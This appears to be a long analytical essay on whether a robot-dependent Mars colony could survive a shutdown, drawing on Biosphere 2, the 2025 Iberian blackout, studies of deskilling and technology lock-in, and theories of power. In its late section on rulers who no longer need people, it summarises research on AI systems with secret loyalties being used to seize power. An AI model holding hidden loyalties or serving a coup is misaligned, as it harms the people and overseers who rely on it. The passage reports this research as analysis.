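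The crew didn't know this at the time. On 27 January 1993, Taber MacCallum (1993) wrote from inside, in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions*, "We don't know where all the oxygen has gone." The carbon dioxide scrubber he had designed accounted for only about a fifth of the loss. He suspected the soil, because nothing else in the building was big enough to hold 12,000 kilograms of oxygen.

The crew detected the problem quickly but took more than 16 months to find the cause. Meanwhile, the oxygen shortage gave them fatigue, migraines and sleeplessness, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that the managers decided to pump in oxygen after the crew's doctor could no longer do a simple sum. This is a good reason to include S_min in Turyshev's formula, because a stock of breathable air stops being useful long before it is gone, and a crew that waits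 too long may be unable to carry out the repair.

The rescue came from outside. Nelson, another member of the crew, recalls in *Pushing Our Limits* that Mission Control filled a chamber with oxygen-rich air and that he felt decades younger within minutes of going in. But this reserve only delayed the shortage, because it didn't remove the cause. Allen and Nelson (1999), in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)*, report that the added oxygen raised the level to about 19.5%, after which it fell to 18.3% over the remaining eight months. At that rate it would have returned to its lowest point in about three years, and probably sooner, because those months included the sunniest part of the year.

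Dempster calculates that the oxygen decline would have gone unnoticed if the building had leaked as little as 1% of its air a day, because fresh air would have replaced the missing oxygen. A leak on the Moon would only let air out. But a colony that regularly topped up its air from tanks could mistake a similar loss for ordinary consumption, and discover it only when the deliveries or the robots that filled the tanks stopped.

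Biosphere 2 also gives some evidence on the hours test. Allen and Nelson report that crew members worked an average of 66 hours a week, which would come to about 3,400 hours a year. The measurements cover September 1992 to May 1993, including the months with the least oxygen. So working 3,000 hours a year in an emergency is possible, at least for healthy volunteers.

The amount of work is less reassuring. The planners had expected each person to spend about 24 hours a week running the place, but the crew needed about 44. An error of that size would be fatal to the example colony, whose margin is only 20% of the survival work. Farming and livestock took 34% of the crew's time, or about 1,170 hours a year per person, and still provided only 81% of their food. At that rate, farming for 200 people would take around 233,000 of the 300,000 hours the example colony allows for all survival work.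 A larger farm with better light and more machinery would need fewer hours per person, but people who had just stopped their robots might have lost some of that machinery too.

The equipment took much less work than the farm. Biosphere 2 had 120 pumps and 50 air handlers inside, along with spares for every type of pump. Allen and Nelson put the maintenance of all the technical systems at about 30 person-hours a week, although their breakdown of the crew's time implies about 50 for maintenance and repairs together. The crew found the computer program for scheduling this work too complicated and slow. But most of the equipment was new, and pumps usually last much longer than two years.

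Biosphere 2 differs from a colony in several ways. Nobody there switched off any robots, and the oxygen loss came from soil and concrete that a colony might not have. An energy centre outside the seal supplied electricity, heating and cooling. Without cooling, the inside could have passed 60°C within several hours on a summer day, a much shorter time limit than any in the example colony's table. Staff outside could also change the control system's settings. The airlocks were unlocked, and the managers occasionally reminded the crew that they could leave. Residents on Mars who failed the stock test would have nobody outside to help them.

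### Restarting a dead grid

A power grid can fail much faster than the oxygen supply did in Biosphere 2, where the decline took 16 months. On 28 April 2025, nearly 60 million people lost electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that drove the voltage too high and made generators disconnect one after another. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected only 24 seconds after the first major loss of generation.

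Part of the Spanish grid failure is directly relevant to the hours test. The grid had shunt reactors, coils that operators connect to lower the voltage, and staff switched them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest. More staff wouldn't have helped much. Some work in a colony also has to be done faster than people can do it, such as protecting a power supply or closing a bulkhead after a puncture, so people can't take it over however many hours a year they work. Residents who stop their decision software therefore still need simple automatic protection that works without it.

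Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Engineers begin with a few stations that can start by themselves, a procedure called a black start. Each one supplies a nearby line and a small amount of demand, forming an electrical island in which supply and demand must stay in balance. The engineers use the island's power to start other stations, gradually enlarge the island, and connect it to neighbouring islands once their alternating currents are in step.

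They did this on 28 April. Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30, after some first attempts failed and certain lines repeatedly tripped, according to Power Peak Digest. Units meant to be capable of a black start sometimes failed, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. In northern Portugal, the restart relied on Tapada do Outeiro, a 990-megawatt gas plant that sells nothing on the market and exists solely as a reserve (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025, *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*).

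Spain's nuclear plants couldn't help, because the four reactors that had been generating had shut down safely and needed emergency generators to power their cooling. A colony whose main source of electricity was a reactor could face the same problem. After a shutdown, the reactor would need power from another source unless it could cool itself without pumps.

Spain's neighbours supplied electricity almost at once. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that the first substation to come back was Hernani, near the French border, at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Linnert and colleagues report that France later supplied up to 2 gigawatts and Morocco 0.9. Together this was only about 11% of the demand Spain was meeting the next morning, but it was steady power from grids that were already running. About half of Spain's demand was restored by 23:00 and nearly all of it by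 07:00. pv Europe reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and that the expert panel credited prepared procedures and fallback strategies.

The two countries could probably have restarted without help, since they had gas and hydroelectric stations capable of a black start, but nobody knows how much longer it would have taken. For a hospital with a day of generator fuel, a few more hours would have made no difference, but a delay of two days could have been disastrous. An isolated colony would have no live grid next door, so it would have to estimate its restoration time without outside help and allow for a failed first attempt. The panel's final report recommends compulsory black-start tests every three years, according to Digital Substation. A colony would have at least as much reason to test that its emergency generator starts.

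In other respects, restarting the Iberian grid was harder than restarting a colony's would be. At the per-person rate in Turyshev's case without local manufacturing, 200 residents would need about 2.4 megawatts, roughly a ten-thousandth of Spain's demand. A grid that small might have a few generators, all within walking distance of the control room. A trained crew could perhaps restart it in an hour or two, long before the ten days of air ran out.

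But the Spanish and Portuguese engineers were mostly reconnecting equipment that still worked. They had thousands of trained colleagues, and once the power was back, the same automatic systems ran the grid. Colony residents who had shut down their robots and decision software would have to run everything else by hand after restoring power.

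## How do lost skills and past investment close the way back?

The hours test counts all 120 workers in the example colony as able to do essential work by hand. That holds only if they learned the work and haven't forgotten it. Robots that do 80% of the work also take away most of the chances to learn it, so manual capacity can shrink while the population and the stores stay the same. The colony can also lose the ability to return to human labor if it keeps buying machines that only robots can run.

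### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the skill problem, based on chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can because they think people are unreliable. Operators are left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must take over when the automatic system fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operators no longer have the easy parts to practise on.

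Taking over from an automatic system is partly a physical skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the system may have become a novice again. When people have to step in, something has probably already gone wrong, so they would need more skill than usual.

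Finding the fault takes knowledge, and people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace practice, because people remember little of what they have never applied. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In plants run by hand, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving. A resident woken by an alarm from the air plant would have to start looking for the fault without that preparation.

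Watching the machines is a poor substitute for running them. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She also warned that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have. A colony that robots had built before anyone arrived, as Musk proposes, would have no former manual operators to rely on, even at the start.

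In her paper, she argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. One of her anecdotes counts against her argument. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Some colonists might also keep their skills because they liked using them.

### Unaided performance after machine help

Some recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was used on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

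Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the software on, the later rate was 25.3%, still below the original 28.4%, but that difference could be due to chance once Budzyń and colleagues adjust for other factors.

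An observational study like this can't show that the software caused the fall. All four centres adopted it within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison group without it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland, for example, suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and some of that may be regression to the mean, in which an ordinary quarter follows an unusually good one.

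The fall also seems too quick to be caused by forgetting, since doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, their attention might recover once they knew the software was gone for good, which would be better for a colony than a real loss of knowledge. A separate study, by Okumura and colleagues, is more favourable to the software, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as a "reassuring signal".

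Randomised experiments remove most of these doubts about cause, because chance decides who gets the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, run online with 1,222 participants. In the largest, people worked through fraction problems, and half of them could ask GPT-5 for help on all but the last three. On those three, the people who had been given AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. In a reading test, the scores were 76% and 89%, and the people who had used AI skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others.

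An earlier fractions experiment produced a bigger difference, 57% to 74%, but its rules for excluding participants probably removed more weak performers from the group without AI. In all three experiments, the help lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and participants took the test immediately afterward. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

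A trial with programmers comes closer to job training. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers write code with a software library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), and the assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which Shen and Tamkin think is because the unassisted developers made more mistakes and had to fix them. In a colony, the time needed to restore a failed system includes the time it takes to find the error.

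Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four developers who let it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own methods, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a larger trial with about a thousand high-school students. A GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but those students scored 17% lower than others on a later exam taken without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. These results suggest that people learn less when the machine does the exercise for them, though the review cautions that the trials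 didn't directly measure who did the thinking.

All this makes everyday output a poor guide to what residents could do without the robots. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people did better while using AI than they did afterwards without it. A colony with good harvests and clean water could similarly overestimate what its own workers can do.

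### What pilots forget

Those trials lasted minutes or months, while a colony might run on robots for decades. Airline pilots are a better comparison for long disuse, because they learned to fly by hand and then spent much of their careers supervising an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested pilots' remaining manual skills by turning off the automation in stages.

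The pilots did better than Bainbridge might have predicted. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

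If colonists lose skills the way pilots do, someone who once learned to harvest lettuce or change a filter could probably still do it years later. The ability to plan a month of repairs, or to work out why carbon dioxide is rising in one module, would be more likely to fade. Since farming takes so many hours, the colony might still be able to do much of its manual work but lose the few people who could tell the others what to do.

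### Skill loss in the example colony

None of these studies gives a yearly rate at which mechanics or growers lose their skills, so the rate here is an assumption. Suppose a tenth of the remaining skilled workers lose theirs each year without practice, and each worker who keeps them can work 3,000 hours a year in an emergency. The colony needs 300,000 hours for survival work.

| Years without practice (illustration) | Skilled workers | Emergency capacity (hours a year) | Margin (hours a year) |
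|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 360,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 108 | 324,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 97 | 291,600 | −8,400 |
| 5 | 71 | 212,600 | −87,400 |

The colony drops below the requirement after about 21 months. It has the same 120 healthy workers, and the robots still do their jobs, so nothing in daily life would reveal the change.

The calculation assumes that people who have lost a skill contribute nothing, which is harsh because they could still carry trays and follow instructions. If they did half as much useful work as a skilled person, the colony would stay above 300,000 hours for nearly four years. If they contributed nothing, but only a twentieth of the skilled workers lost their skills each year, it would stay above that level for about three and a half years. Either change postpones the problem by a couple of years, which isn't much for a permanent settlement.

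Residents also do 20% of the essential work in normal times, and they would stay good at that part. If they do a little of everything, they keep some practice in every trade. But if they do only what the robots can't, they are left with what Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection of tasks, and may never work on the water plant.

The stock test also becomes harder to pass, because people who have lost the skill of diagnosis need longer to restore a service. In the example colony, restarting the air supply takes three days and could take ten before the reserve ran out. But the three-day figure holds only if somebody knows what to do, and diagnosis alone took the crew of Biosphere 2 more than a year.

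### Skills that nobody learns

People may stop learning a job before any machine can do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. When a task looks likely to be automated, companies and individuals have less reason to develop human skill at it, so they invest in machines instead. With fewer skilled people available, automation becomes more likely and more necessary, which confirms the original expectation. The paper is about whole economies, and it presents this as a plausible mechanism without measuring it.

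Coding schools may offer an early example. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a school whose co-founder said the business had become unviable partly because of AI's effect on entry-level jobs. At Epicodus, another school, enrolment fell by more than 75% in a year, but the school didn't publicly blame AI. The review also mentions the bankruptcy of the education company 2U, which news coverage attributed to debt, competition and regulation. So expectations about AI probably kept some students away, but we can't tell from these cases how many.

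In a colony, the expected arrival of a robot could discourage people from learning the skill it will replace. A 17-year-old might consider spending three years learning to repair gas processors when a robot that repairs them is due in four. She would get only one year of use from her training, so she sensibly learns something else. The instructor, left without students, takes another job. If the robot comes five years late, the colony has neither the robot nor a mechanic to repair the processors during the delay.

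A colony can fail the hours test even if nobody forgets anything, because skilled workers retire and their replacements may never learn the manual work. Suppose people in the example colony work for 30 years, so that four of the 120 retire each year and four young people replace them. If none of the newcomers learns the manual work, 100 skilled workers are left after five years, just enough to supply 300,000 hours. A year later there are 96, and the colony fails the test.

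It is normally reasonable not to train for work that machines will soon do, and an economy that kept training people for every old trade would waste a lot of effort. On Earth, a wrong guess about which skills will be needed is fairly easy to correct, because wages rise, people retrain and employers hire from elsewhere. An isolated colony can't hire from elsewhere in an emergency, and ordinary wages don't reward a skill that is mainly valuable when the robots stop.

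### Why each purchase favours the next

Past spending can also keep a colony dependent on its robots, because the robots already exist and take little work to keep running, while the colony would have to build a manual system from scratch. The hours residents once spent on the robots aren't themselves a reason to keep them, since those hours are gone whatever the colony does next.

The economist Brian Arthur gave the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer one technology and some the other. But each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because experience improves it and support for it grows. An adopter's benefit is

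benefit = a + r × n

where a is the technology's basic value to that adopter, n is the number of earlier adoptions and r is how much each of those adds.

The example colony might choose between equipment that only robots can run and equipment that people can also run. Suppose growers save 600 hours a year with a robot-only machine and 500 with one that people can also run, while plant engineers save 500 with the first and 600 with the second. Each machine already installed adds 20 hours a year to the saving from a new one of the same type, because they share spare parts, software and repair experience.

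At first each group buys what it prefers, and the lead moves back and forth depending on who needs a machine. But once there are six more robot-only machines than hand-operable ones, the shared benefits are worth 120 hours, more than the engineers' preference of 100. From then on the engineers buy robot-only machines too, and the lead can only grow. Hand-operable equipment could gain a lasting lead in the same way. Arthur shows that if the benefits keep growing like this, one technology is certain to take the whole market eventually, and early chance events determine which one.

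The result depends on the benefits continuing to grow. If the bonus for shared parts and experience never exceeded 80 hours, the engineers would always prefer hand-operable machines and both types would survive.

Two features of a colony make the robot-only outcome more likely than it is in the symmetrical example. First, hand-operable equipment loses value as people forget how to use it, so each robot-only purchase can make that equipment less useful as well as making other robot-only equipment more useful. Second, the hours a machine saves in a normal year don't include the value of being able to survive a shutdown. All 200 residents share that benefit, but a department comparing two machines has little reason to count it.

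### Equipment with no place for people

Some design choices physically keep people out. Human workers need corridors, lighting, safe temperatures and breathable air, which are all expensive in a sealed habitat. A designer who expects only robots to enter a module can save most of that cost.

The denser greenhouse racks described earlier are an example. Suppose aisles take up a third of the greenhouse floor. Filling half of the aisle space with racks would increase the growing area by a quarter, which would appeal to a colony short of food. But to let people back in, the residents would have to remove the added racks, a fifth of the enlarged growing area, just after losing the robots that tended the crops. If that took 30 days, restoring food production would take 180 days instead of 150, and the example colony's food gap would grow from 30 days to 60.

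Controls can exclude people as effectively as narrow aisles can. A valve with a motor and no handle is lighter and has one less place to leak, but nobody can turn it when the motor's controller is dead. Bainbridge saw a similar danger for operators who had learned to depend on computer displays, because they could lose the displays in the same emergency that required them to take over. She endorsed a suggestion to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant and leave only the finer detail to software.

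People can also lose control of a system if they can't follow its decisions. Bainbridge argued that if humans must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a speed and by methods that humans can follow, even if these aren't the most efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees can't trace where the reasoning went wrong. If a colony let software run its air plant by rules nobody understood, the colonists might be able to work every valve by hand but not know which ones to turn.

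A colony can reasonably exclude people from work that is too fast for them, such as closing a bulkhead after a puncture, but it would be a mistake to exclude them for the same reason from work they could do, such as running a greenhouse. Bainbridge says a process that can fail dangerously within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment required. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

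### Could the colony pay to avoid it?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think costly lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived only because typists had already learned it. They found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better, and noted that its inventor, August Dvorak, had been involved in some of the tests that favoured it.

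*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues more broadly that if nobody could have known another technology would turn out better, the outcome is bad luck, because no wiser decision was available. If people could have known, somebody had a reason to act. The owner of the better technology can offer early discounts or guarantees, and its future users can agree to adopt it together. On this view, lock-in is a real failure only when people knew of a better path that was worth its cost and still didn't take it.

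A colony of 200 has some advantages here, because its residents can meet in one room and a council can act for all of them without waiting for a market. Acting early would also require a smaller incentive. In the illustration above, when robot-only machines lead by six, the engineers gain 20 hours a year by choosing another one, so the council could change their minds by offering slightly more than that for each machine. When the lead reaches 20, the same choice saves them 300 hours a year, and the council would have to offer 15 times as much.

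But foresight is hard, because residents can lose the ability to run the colony by hand without anything visibly going wrong. The market remedy also relies on someone who would profit from promoting the better alternative. The maker of a good hand-operable pump might do that, but nobody owns the residents' ability to run the colony by hand, and the company that supplies the robots may prefer that they lose it. The people with the most at stake may not have been born yet, so they can't pay to preserve it.

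Timing weakens the argument further. The people who decide whether a greenhouse has aisles or a valve has a handle will mostly be designers on Earth, working under pressure to save mass, years before anyone lives in the colony. Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is strongest at that stage, when someone who foresees the problem can still fix it by changing a drawing. Even if they saw the problem clearly, residents who inherit a finished robot-only habitat and have never worked in it by hand would need spare hours, materials and teachers to undo it.

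## Who gains power when a colony cannot do without its robots?

Residents who inherit a habitat that only robots can run depend on whoever gives the robots their orders. Even if that person or company never threatens anybody, both sides know what would happen if the robots stopped, and this affects every negotiation between them about prices, rules and repairs.

### Dependence as a source of power

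The sociologist Richard Emerson offered one of the simplest accounts of how dependence turns into power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that nobody is powerful in general, because people have power only over somebody in particular. Suppose A can provide something that B wants. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants it, and falls if B can get it elsewhere at a reasonable cost. Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and sets it equal to that dependence:

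power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The equation also holds with A and B exchanged, so the residents have power over their operator if the operator wants something that only the residents can provide.

Residents can't choose to need less air, so the operator's power over them depends almost entirely on whether they have other ways to get it. If they can run the air plant by hand, the operator has little power over them through the air supply. That power grows each time a mechanic retires without a successor, even if the operator did nothing to cause the loss. On Emerson's definition, power exists even when nobody uses it, so a long record of good behaviour by the operator doesn't show that the residents are free to refuse a demand.

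The example colony gives a rough idea of how much an operator could demand. Suppose the colony had stored enough food to survive a shutdown. Without the robots, its 120 workers would have to do 300,000 hours of survival work a year. With the robots running, they do only 120,000 hours of essential work. The operator could therefore demand goods or services worth up to 180,000 hours a year, or 1,500 hours per worker, before stopping the robots would mean less work for the residents. Even residents who could survive a shutdown might therefore accept very harsh terms. The colony as it stands fails the stock test on food, so its residents don't have the option of a shutdown they could survive.

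According to Emerson, an unequal relationship can become more equal in four ways. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find another source for it. It can make the stronger party value the relationship more, often by offering status. Or it can leave the stronger party with fewer alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. Colonists cannot care less about having air, but manual skill or a second operator could give them another source. Offering status might work well on a company whose owner wants to be remembered for settling Mars. A union would work only if the operator needed the workers.

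The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (discussed in Eichengreen, *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*) that a country gains influence over its trading partners from its power to interrupt trade. The threat is strongest when an interruption would hurt the partner far more than the country making the threat. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. A company on Earth with 200 customers on Mars could have similar power over them.

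Hirschman also pointed out that some people in the weaker country earn their living from the trade and will argue for keeping it on almost any terms. In a colony, these might be the technicians the operator employs. They would also understand the robots best, so their neighbours would have trouble judging their advice.

In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2012) distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if a disruption elsewhere quickly hurts it under its existing policies, and vulnerable if it would still suffer after changing those policies as well as it could. What a country imports also matters, since one that buys all its oil abroad depends more on its suppliers than one that spends the same amount on foreign furs and perfume.

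In the example colony, air has high sensitivity and fairly low vulnerability, since the reserve is short but people can restart the plant before it runs out. It would be months before anyone went hungry, so food has low sensitivity, but its vulnerability is high because the residents couldn't replace the robots' work in time. Although the threat to the air sounds worse, an operator who withdrew the greenhouse robots would therefore have more lasting power than one who withdrew the robots that serve the air plant.

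Keohane and Nye note that the less dependent side can sometimes use its advantage on unrelated issues as well. An operator could use its control of the greenhouse to influence an election or the choice of a judge.

### What an operator could withhold

All this assumes that the operator withdraws only the robots' labour. An operator who also controls the plant's software could lock the residents out of it. They might know exactly how to restart the air supply but be unable to operate the pumps. They would then have to bypass or replace the controllers, and in the example colony they could spend at most seven extra days on this before the air reserve ran out.

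Some manufacturers on Earth can already lock their machines remotely. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. Most people would approve of this use, but a farmer who owns such a machine depends on someone else's judgement about when to lock it.

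Withholding repairs would work much more slowly. If the example colony's robots last ten years, it has to replace about ten a year. Without new robots or parts, annual robot work would fall by another 48,000 hours each year. The residents have 120,000 hours a year left over from essential work, so they could cover the loss for two and a half years if they had the skills, though by the end they would have closed the school and the clinic. That may be long enough to negotiate or find another supplier on Earth.

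The operator can use software updates as a threat in two ways. It can refuse to fix a known fault, which the residents may not notice until it causes a breakdown. Or it can send an update that changes what the robots will do, such as making them accept orders only from people with a paid account. A colony that refuses all updates avoids the second problem but keeps every fault its robots already have.

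The operator's power also depends on where the operator is based. Residents can't reach a company on Earth, but it has customers, staff and bank accounts in countries whose courts can act against it. An operator living in the colony is in practice beyond those courts, but he breathes the same air as everyone else, so he would endanger himself by stopping the air plant. He could still threaten individuals, because although it's hard to cut off one person's air in a shared dome, he could easily refuse someone a meal, a pressure suit or a seat on the next ship.

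### Does space favour tyranny?

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks colonies would tend towards tyranny even without robots. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), he argues that deadly surroundings will force settlements to regulate behaviour more strictly than anywhere on Earth, including polar bases. One careless person at an airlock could kill everybody, so a colony has good reason to monitor its airlocks, inspect equipment and punish mistakes, but officials could later use the same powers against their critics.

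Oxygen is central to Cockell's account of how tyranny could arise in space. Nobody on Earth can own the air, but colonists would have to get theirs from an oxygen plant, and whoever controlled the plant could control them. He adds in *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) that the technical design and isolation of the early settlements would encourage tyranny. He also worries that the laws needed to protect freedom there might be so extensive that they became oppressive themselves.

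This argument rests on physical conditions, and no data on colonies support it. Submarines, Antarctic stations and the space station have strict rules and dangerous surroundings without being tyrannies, but their crews go home after a few months and their commanders answer to governments on Earth. A few desperate people could wreck a sealed habitat, so its rulers would also be in some danger. That might make them more considerate, or it might give them an excuse to watch everyone more closely, which would take little effort if robots did the watching.

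Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College in London, shares the worry but is more hopeful. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), he proposes that every colony should belong from its founding to a larger federal system that guarantees its residents' rights. Local administrators would then find those rights hard to abolish. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 without any becoming totalitarian.

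Crawford also answers the objection that the solar system is too big for one government. A message from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787, while one from Earth to Mars takes at most about 20 minutes.

The American example is less encouraging than he suggests. Federal guarantees coexisted with slavery until 1865, and southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting for much of the following century. When the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court over school integration in 1957, President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock. A judge on Earth could send an order to Mars in 20 minutes, but anyone sent to enforce it might take more than two years to arrive, and the dispute would probably be over by then.

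Federal membership could still help against an operator on Earth, because a federal court could fine or jail that operator. Crawford concedes that humanity is a long way from creating such a government, but adds that it is also a long way from colonising the solar system.

### When rulers no longer need people

Rulers have usually needed people, which gave them a practical reason to treat people well. This is the central argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep economies and governments serving human interests. People do it deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because no economy or government has been able to function without human work.

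Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools, extended political rights and avoided provoking soldiers' families because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. If machines do all these jobs, laws and elections may stay the same, but the government loses much of its reason to heed them.

A strike in the example colony would withdraw a fifth of the essential work, but whether the operator would care depends on which work stopped. Emerson thinks the decisive reason a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder is that good pitchers are harder to find, rather than that the pitcher does more for the team. By that reasoning, residents who harvest lettuce would have little bargaining power if a robot could take over the next morning, while the only person able to rebuild a gas processor would have a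 great deal.

The robots' supervisors might have the most power. There might be only nine of them, and they could halt the fleet more easily than the other 111 workers could. Power would then pass to a small group of residents, without any company on Earth being involved. If better software cut supervision to one or two jobs, an operator on Earth could take those over too, at least for faults that can wait for a signal from Earth.

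Strikers in a colony would also endanger themselves, since they rely on the work they stop doing. Refusing to produce exports or pay taxes would be safer. But if robots produce the exports as well, the operator loses nothing when the residents stay at home. A council that gets its revenue from the robots' output could likewise ignore people who refused to pay.

Many people have rights without doing any work. Pensioners in democracies keep the vote, for example, and in many countries they do rather well out of elections. This is consistent with the argument, because those pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children's labour. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has seen a society that needed hardly anyone's labour. Their paper proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure its strength.

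*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. It argues that AI systems could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup requires today, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the parliament building.

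Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. A colony might face all three from the start. Its robots would be designed to obey their operator, the residents might have no way to check the software for hidden instructions, and one company could hold all the controls.

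The paper deals mainly with states and their armies, and a colony of 200 is a much easier target. A robot there could enforce an order without a weapon, by closing a valve. But no one has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on the AI systems doing what their leader wants, which is a different danger from software that acts against everyone's orders.

### Zubrin's scarce settlers

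Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, expects Mars to be unusually free because workers will be scarce. Kulveit and colleagues likewise link people's power to the need for their labour. In *The Case for Mars* (1996), Zubrin compares Mars with the American frontier, where a shortage of workers kept wages high. Labour would be even scarcer on Mars, so employers would have to compete for every settler, and a colony that mistreated its people would have nobody to replace them.

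Zubrin also expects the shortage of workers to make settlers inventive, especially in robotics and other ways of saving labour. But if their robots are good enough, labour stops being scarce and the settlers lose the bargaining power that the shortage gave them. An operator whose robots did 95% of the work would have much less reason to worry about losing a welder.

Even scarce workers aren't necessarily free. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that when land is plentiful and workers are few, landowners have a strong reason to force workers to stay. His example was Russia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where the government helped the nobility turn peasants into serfs. American settlers could often move on if they disliked an employer. A Martian worker who left the only habitat would die, so in this respect Mars might resemble Russia more than America.

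Crawford reports another of Zubrin's arguments from a 2021 talk, that tyrannical colonies will fail to attract settlers because free people won't emigrate to them. Crawford replies that most immigrants to the United States moved to a country that already had a stable government and a constitution, so their choice is no argument for doing without one. He also reports Cockell's point, made after the talk, that a totalitarian government on Earth could found a colony.

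Being able to choose where to settle protects people only until they arrive, and it doesn't protect children born in the colony, who never had the choice. An operator might offer excellent terms while recruiting and worse ones ten years later, when the habitat was full and the robots did most of the work. Concern for its reputation would restrain an operator that wanted to keep recruiting, but not one whose colony had stopped growing.

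### Evidence from oil states

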